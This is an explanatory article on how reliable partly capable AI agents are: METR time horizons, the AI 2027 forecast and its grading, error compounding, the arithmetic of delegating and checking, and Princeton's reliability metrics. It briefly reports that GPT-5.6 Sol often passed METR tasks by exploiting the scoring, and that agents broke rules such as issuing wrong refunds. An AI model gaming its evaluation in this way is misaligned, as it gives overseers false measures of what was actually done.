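# How reliable partly capable AI agents are, and how they are changing the work they enter

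## What partly capable AI agents are, and what was forecast for them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. By 2025 companies were selling agents that write software, search the web for half an hour before answering a question, or operate a browser much as a person would. An agent is partly capable when it sometimes completes a task but can't be counted on to do so. Its usefulness and its effect on a line of work depend a good deal on who finds its mistakes and how long that takes.

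A language model on its own only takes in text and generates more text. That is enough for a chatbot. Someone who wants to add up the month's expenses can ask a chatbot how to write the formula, or paste in the figures and get a total back, but the chatbot cannot open the spreadsheet. An agent can, because of its scaffold: the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back results and decides when it stops. With the same request, an agent might go through these steps:

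1. The scaffold sends the model the request, together with a list of tools: list a folder, open a file, run a formula, put a question to the user.
2. The model generates a line of text in a fixed format that names the folder tool. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the tool, and adds the result (three file names) to the text that the model receives next.
3. The model generates a call to open one of the files, and the scaffold adds its rows to the text.
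4. The model generates a formula that sums the amounts for the current month. The scaffold runs it and returns 1,912.
5. The model generates a sentence giving the total, with no tool call in it. The scaffold treats that as the end and shows the sentence to the user.

Nothing in this loop checks the total. One of the other two files may have been the current one, or a refund may have been entered as an expense. The user sees the same sentence whether or not the total is right, so to check it they have to open the spreadsheet and redo most of the job. The time a person spends on this is the checking time.

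The same model can get different results with different scaffolds, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together. One scaffold might run a formula twice and compare the answers, or pause for confirmation before any purchase, while another might stop the model after twenty steps.

Agents also differ by the work people give them. A personal assistant agent does everyday errands and office tasks, usually by operating a browser or desktop. A coding agent reads, writes, runs and tests code. A research agent searches sources, runs experiments or attempts proofs to answer a research question.

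### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Testers usually report it as average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed. A capable agent can still be unreliable, like an alarm clock that rings on only nine mornings out of ten and can't be trusted for an early flight. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves. It covers whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded request, whether a user can tell in advance when it will fail, and how much damage a failure does.

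Two measures distinguish these. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Over five working days, the clock has a 99.999% chance of ringing at least once (pass@5) and a 59% chance of ringing every day (pass^5). Over more days, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, even though the clock's chance of ringing on any given day stays the same.

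That arithmetic assumes that each morning is an independent draw, which need not be true of agents. Suppose an agent always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at a tenth. Its average accuracy is 90%, like the clock's, but both measures stay at 90% across the ten tasks however many times it repeats them. This agent is much easier to work with than one that fails at random, because a user can learn not to give it the tenth task.

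Which measure matters also depends on whether someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. A programmer with a set of automatic tests can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes. This doesn't work for a task like ordering dinner, because each attempt may place a real order.

### The forecast of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) made a specific forecast about partly capable agents. Its scenario runs from mid-2025 to AI systems that outperform humans at every task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, Eli Lifland had a top all-time ranking on a RAND forecasting platform, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The scenario is best known for its later chapters, about runaway AI research and a race with China. The opening chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", is a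 few paragraphs long and makes five checkable claims. Footnotes give numbers for some of them, which Manuel, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced alongside the text.

- Personal assistant agents struggle to win wide use. Companies advertise them with errands such as ordering a burrito, and the agents ask before they buy anything. The authors forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, against 38% for OpenAI's earlier agent Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert.
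- Coding and research agents begin to transform their professions, outside the public eye. Coding agents take instructions over Slack or Teams and make substantial changes by themselves, sometimes saving hours or even days. The forecast score was 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check each repair.
- Agents are impressive in theory and in selected examples, and unreliable in practice. Social media fills up with stories of bungled tasks.
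- The better agents are expensive, at hundreds of dollars a month.
- Many companies find ways to fit agents into their work anyway.

Some of these five claims are bolder than others. At the time of the forecast, OpenAI already charged $200 a month for its top plan and the coding agent Devin cost $500, so the price claim amounted to a forecast that such prices would last. The claims about unreliability and about companies include no numbers. The boldest claim, that agents begin to transform two professions, comes with a benchmark score that agents could reach without changing either profession.

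The early-2026 chapter describes in more detail what working with such an agent would be like. It centres on Agent-1, a model from the fictional company OpenBrain. Agent-1 has more factual knowledge than any human and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. Since most people can cut a day's work into smaller chunks, the authors suggest thinking of it as a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". They still expected it to be a strong model when a manager had defined its tasks. In a footnote, they predicted that it would match top human experts given eight hours on well-defined AI research engineering tasks.

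In the scenario, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches, but people who can manage teams of AIs and control the quality of their work earn a great deal.

The authors regarded their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland described this trade-off in an August 2026 interview on AXRP's *50* (2026). He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but he still thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses, even individually unlikely ones. The authors also added a note in November 2025 to prevent a misreading of the title. The year 2027 had been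 their single most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, and their median dates were somewhat later.

### The argument over whether it came true

By mid-July 2025, readers were disputing the "Stumbling Agents" chapter. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had just published a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. One participant in an online discussion thought this made the chapter look wrong, because agents could hardly be transforming coding if the tools didn't speed it up.

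A defender thought the chapter correct on all counts and cited a striking figure, that AI now generated half of Google's code. Another participant traced the figure to a Google post about inline completion, in which software finishes a line that a programmer has started typing. It counted characters, and it described something closer to autocomplete than to an agent. The defender's point about dates was better. METR's trial had taken place mostly in March, before the period in the forecast. (The participants then spent several messages on whether mid-July is still the middle of the year.)

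OpenAI's codex-1 model scored 83.86% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the forecast 85%, but that score counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts solved it (pass@8). One participant thought this was fair because a coding agent can try again. Another thought it shouldn't count because the model couldn't identify which of its eight attempts was correct. They disagreed about whether the forecast meant pass@8 or a single attempt, which isn't specified in the footnote.

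By the end of the discussion, the sceptic had granted that the chapter's claims were heavily hedged, but still objected to the impression it gave that unreliable agents nonetheless bring very significant benefits. Nearly everyone could agree that agents bungled tasks and that companies were trying them out. The main disagreement seems to have been over how much benefit agents must bring before a profession has begun to transform.

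*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an assessment from the end of September, was more favourable. It found the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", with reality about a month behind, but acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. A reply pointed out that the scenario came out in April, only about four months before August, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than forecast. The reply added that some scores were still a few points short.

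The forecasters graded their own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which they run, gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as forecast. It puts overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure is widely quoted, but it relates only loosely to agents, since seven of the 15 predictions behind it concern computing power. It also depends on the averaging method. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while a plain mean over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

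The measures most relevant to agents gave mixed results. The authors had forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is less than a fifth of the expected rise, not counting the eight-attempt score from the July argument. On METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, progress was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as forecast. The lower figure comes from comparing progress with the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error.

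They judged the "Stumbling Agents" chapter's claim about personal assistants correct. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, much like the burrito example, and such products had struggled to gain wide use. They called the passage on coding and research agents "fairly accurate", citing Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which by September 2025 was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. They had not seen especially heavy use through Slack or Teams. They found the remaining claims, about unreliability, price and companies, "broadly accurate", and added that coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than they had expected.

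The forecasters graded their own predictions and gave little evidence for their verdicts. Half a billion dollars in revenue is good evidence that programmers wanted the product, but weaker evidence that it transformed their profession. It has no bearing on research agents, for which the forecasters gave no separate evidence. Elsewhere in the same document, they write that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research.

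The AI Futures Project gave itself a lower grade on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research, because uplift was well behind the scenario's schedule. In a reply to a reader, the project explained that it wrote the scenario before METR's trial appeared, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high. It put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025. On this account, it had misjudged the starting level more than the rate of improvement, and the low grade may be too harsh. The same reader had complained that almost all the evidence on uplift, apart from METR's trial, was people's own impressions, and the project agreed that it badly wanted better estimates.

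Later assessments have mostly changed the financial comparisons. A few months after the grading, Lifland wrote that AI company revenue was even further ahead of the scenario and that valuations, far behind schedule in February, were now about on trend. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) identified the uneven success of agents as the area where the forecast had held up well. It noted that Perplexity's and OpenAI's browsers with built-in agents had struggled to catch on, while there had been large advances in coding and research. The article relied on the forecasters' own grading to judge the overall pace.

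The February grading covered only the scenario's predictions for 2025, so it left out the scatterbrained employee and the junior engineers. For 2026, the authors said they would watch studies and surveys of uplift, company revenues and valuations, and time horizons and other benchmarks. None of these measures the hiring of junior software engineers. To keep pace with a central version of their forecast, agents would have to complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate, by the end of the year.

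## How small error rates limit long tasks

Three working weeks at 80% is a demanding target, because a long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, the agent's chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To reach 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, which means cutting its error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who watched only a few steps would probably not notice the difference.

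An agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. The formula assumes that every step is essential, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs mistakes. Real tasks only partly meet these conditions, and since 2025 researchers have been arguing about how far agents depart from them.

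### The half-life model

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has, so Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, measured each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of that human time, however much of the task it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent would have a half-life, the length of task at which its success rate falls to 50%.

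If the half-life is h, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). To find the length of task that it completes 80% of the time, set this equal to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has a 51% chance of completing three in a row. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by another factor of ten.

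Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is why an agent that can do a day's work often can't do two days' work just by continuing.

Ord took the data as a hint that agents fail long tasks because these are chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant on one set of tasks. A constant rate predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

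### How METR builds a time horizon

METR estimates these horizons using the following procedure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes most of it, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds some details.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.
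2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks there were too few usable attempts, so METR uses an expert's value.
3. It launches six independent runs of the agent on each task. Software and human reviewers then look for runs that passed by cheating.
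4. It fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, the curve has the form ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β is the amount by which it falls each time the task doubles in length.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the time at which it crosses 80%.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in the comparison knew little about each task beforehand, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish sooner.

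### Why 80% horizons are so short

Recent models have much shorter 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts. The measured values below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that quotes METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The predictions are 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
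| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest gap. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so on Ord's account its 80% horizon should be nearly four hours, but the measured figure is 70 minutes. The 95% intervals are wide, at 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50% horizon and 27 to 170 minutes for the 80% horizon, so this one model wouldn't refute Ord. But all six models have shorter 80% horizons than his account predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found 80% horizons four to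 six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The two values for Opus 4.6 imply a shallow curve, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by about a third. When task length increases from 12 hours to 24, the success rate on this curve falls from 50% to about 40%, while the half-life model predicts a fall to 25%. For short tasks, the half-life model's estimates are too high, at 93% for a 70-minute task compared with 80% on the fitted curve.

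METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, suggest a reason. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, which it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks.

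So the 50% is largely an average over tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't, and the time a task takes a human only loosely predicts which it can do. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes and its 50% horizon about 66 minutes, a ratio of one to six, even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

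Ord had warned about this effect in a footnote in 2025, but the debate did not focus on it at first. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that this rate fell as tasks went on, for every model and for people. Ord was convinced, and in his February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. He concluded that agents do better than he had thought on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

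That is a fair description of the average curve, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curve doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for all six models in the table, the whole curve could have come from failure rates that stay constant within each task but differ between tasks, or from rates that rise during each task.

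Repeated runs can help tell these apart. If failure rates are constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao found that two successes at the shorter length were more likely than one at double the length, which suggests that the failure rate rises with length. In the newer data, this didn't hold for any leading model when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The paper's only author credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. So far, the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they go along has little support.

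The shape of the curve matters most for jobs that need very high reliability. For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes under the half-life model and about 19 seconds if METR's logistic curve is extended. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different 99% horizons. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives one 20 times shorter than METR's, though the two fit about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the estimate.

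### When errors do not compound

An error spoils a long task only if it is left uncorrected. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 1 in 1,000 and its chance of completing the task rises to 90%, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

An agent can fix a mistake only if it gets some sign that something is wrong. When a program crashes or a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which can try something else. But if an agent adds up the wrong spreadsheet, it gets an ordinary-looking number and no error message. The mistake must also be reversible. An agent can keep rewriting a faulty function, for example, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

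There is some evidence that agents have got better at recovering from mistakes. In its original paper, METR compared transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent with 32 by a later model. It found that the later model adapted to mistakes much better, while the GPT-4 agent tended to repeat the action that had failed. The later agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. This was a qualitative reading of a few dozen transcripts, so it doesn't measure how many errors agents repair.

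People may still be better at recovering from errors. In the data that Ord used, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, their success at 12 hours would be below 1%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Hamilton likewise estimated that failure rates fall more steeply for people than for models, and suggested that people correct their errors better. But the human results pool people of different abilities, and that alone would make their success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer, much as mixing easy and hard tasks does for an agent.

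Errors also stay contained when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that gets 99% of them right leaves about ten wrong answers. If each problem needed the answer to the one before, the same error rate would almost certainly make the final answer wrong.

### The trend, and the limits of the measurement

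METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was still 196 days since 2019, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the new tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later fit, which Metavert quotes from the data file, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

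In the original paper, 80% horizons and 50% horizons had nearly the same doubling time (204 and 207 days), so the ratio between them stays roughly the same as both grow. An agent with a longer horizon can do a given job more reliably, but there are always longer jobs that it sometimes completes but can't be trusted with.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. The move to new tasks in January raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the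 horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The scoring is also narrow. A program checks each result, and agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole.

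Since May 2026, METR has warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. According to Metavert, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR issued the warning alongside its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was 17.4 hours with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

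Cheating also made the measurement harder. On 26 June 2026, METR published three values for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often passed tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, about 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regarded none of these values as robust. The 11.3-hour value is the most relevant to someone who wants the job done, because it counts faked results as failures, though the model might have done some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

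The forecasters' end-of-year target of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, is still a long way off. The longest 80% horizon in METR's file is 3.1 hours, for a model from April. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach only about 12 hours by the end of December. This is an extrapolation, because METR hadn't published 80% horizons for the newer leading models as of October, but growth would have had to speed up enormously to close the tenfold gap.

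On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that are more open-ended and much longer than before. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

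In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also published in November, the investor and writer Ramez Naam objects to applying horizons to real work at all. He argues that in OpenAI's own data on internal tasks, the 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so shorter horizons on real work aren't surprising. The slower growth is harder to interpret, because people may give better agents harder jobs, which would hold down the success rate on real work even as the agents improve.

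### When delegating saves time

An agent that fails 30% of the time can still be worth using. Whether it is depends largely on the checking time. Suppose a person briefs the agent, checks the result, and does the whole job themselves if the agent has failed. Delegating saves time when

briefing time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to redo the job) < time to do the job oneself

Suppose a person could do a job in 60 minutes, or spend 5 minutes briefing an agent that has a 70% chance of success. The person would have to redo the job 30% of the time, which adds 18 minutes on average. If checking the agent's work takes 10 minutes, delegating takes an average of 5 + 10 + 18 = 33 minutes and saves 27. If checking takes 40 minutes, delegating takes an average of 63 minutes, 3 more than doing the job without the agent. The break-even point is 37 minutes of checking.

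Faster checking can save more time than a better agent. If checking takes 40 minutes, raising the agent's success rate from 70% to 95% cuts the total time from 63 minutes to 48. Keeping the 70% agent but shortening the check to 10 minutes cuts it to 33. Even with an agent that never failed, the total would be 45 minutes if the user still felt the need to check for 40.

Checking also stops errors from compounding if the job can be split into pieces. Under the half-life model, an agent with a two-hour half-life has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour job, close to the example above, but only a 6% chance of completing an eight-hour job. Someone who hands over all eight hours as a single job can expect to spend about seven and a half hours redoing the work. If they split it into eight one-hour pieces, and brief and check each one as above, they can expect to spend about 33 minutes on each,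 or under four and a half hours in total. This lends some support to *AI 2027*'s description of agents as like a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. The calculation assumes that each hour's work is still quick to check on its own, which won't hold if the pieces only make sense together.

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it takes 10 minutes and catches nine failures out of ten. Then 3% of jobs go out with an unnoticed error. The person's own time drops slightly, to about 31 minutes, because they redo fewer jobs, but each missed error takes up someone's time later. If it takes up ten hours on average, that adds 18 minutes per job and the total is 49 minutes, still less than 60. At 20 hours the total is 67 minutes, and delegating no longer saves time.

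Counting only the time spent briefing, checking and redoing work makes an agent appear to save more time when its work is checked less thoroughly. If the check catches only half of the failures, the person spends just 24 minutes per job, but 15% of jobs go out wrong, and delegating loses time overall once each missed error wastes more than four hours. People make mistakes in their own work too, so only the errors the agent adds beyond those should count against it.

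## Tests that run the same task many times

The agent in those calculations had the same 70% chance of success on every job. A real agent may instead fail at the same jobs every time, and testers can only find this out by running each job several times.

Two agents can both average 60% but differ in consistency. A predictable agent always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance on each attempt at any task. Over five runs, the predictable agent solves 60% of the tasks every time (pass^5), compared with about 8% (0.6^5) for the erratic agent. But the erratic agent solves about 99% of the tasks at least once (pass@5), compared with 60% for the predictable agent.

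Researchers at the company Sierra built τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark that was early to report pass^k for agents. As The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* explains, a simulated customer asks for something like a refund or a changed booking, and a program checks whether the agent left the business's database in the right state. The researchers reported that even the best models of the time solved fewer than half of the tasks in a single run.

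### Four dimensions of reliability

The most thorough study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, categories drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defines 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

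For **consistency**, the metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. Testers run each task several times and find p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The predictable agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, and how much time and money it uses. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless.

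For **robustness**, testers change the conditions and see how much accuracy falls. Prompt robustness is

accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions

with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.8. Two similar ratios cover failing tools and changes in the format of data.

For **predictability**, testers ask the agent how confident it is in each result. To measure calibration, they group the tasks by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks that the agent solved:

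calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task but solves only 60% of them scores 0.7.

If the erratic agent always stated 60% confidence, its calibration would be perfect, but its user couldn't tell which results to check. Discrimination measures this separately. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

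**Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, is how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to the worst violation in the task. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, always with medium severity, scores 0.95. But an agent that causes serious damage on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, which sounds excellent. For this reason, the overall reliability score leaves out safety and averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

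### How the Princeton team tested agents

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps, and an answer has to match the correct one exactly. People typically get more than 90% right. The team used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, about a third of the total. From τ-bench, it used 26 of the 50 airline tasks and dropped the rest because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

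Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the generated text, to zero. They note that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at ordinary settings.

The team then used GPT-4o to reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. Test software injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls, and in other runs it changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team also used GPT-4o to search the transcripts for violations, such as refunding too much or opening a customer's account without checking their identity.

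### Small gains in reliability

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

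The ranges below cover all 15 agents. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Measure | Both benchmarks | GAIA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7–80.0% | 12.9–79.2% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.69–0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.84 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76–0.96 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.38–0.97 |
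| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Safety | 0.77–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |

The gains look small partly because of the scale. The agent that solves only 16.7% of tasks already has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. The best agent falls short of 1 by 0.13, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 8% of the time, and a score of 0.55 means that they differed about 28% of the time. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

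Rewording the instructions made some agents much less accurate. The worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy on GAIA, while most leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense in an airline's booking system, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search. Some rewordings may also have changed the task. In one published example, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags in total, though the main results used a different style of rewording.

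Most agents coped well with faults, but the test was probably too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, although all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination on GAIA stayed flat or got worse. The most accurate agent there scored 0.57 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.80, worse than the score of about 0.84 it would have got by stating its average accuracy, 79.2%, on every task. Only two of the 15 agents clearly did better on GAIA than they would have by always stating their own average accuracy. Users therefore can't save time by checking only the results an agent says it is unsure about.

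The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. But each agent had only 130 conversations (five runs of 26 tasks), so a disastrous failure that happens once in 500 conversations would probably not appear.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, because developers can trace or work around failures much more easily when an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, so improving capability might eventually make agents reliable without separate work on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in an appendix for an agent with perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers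 keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

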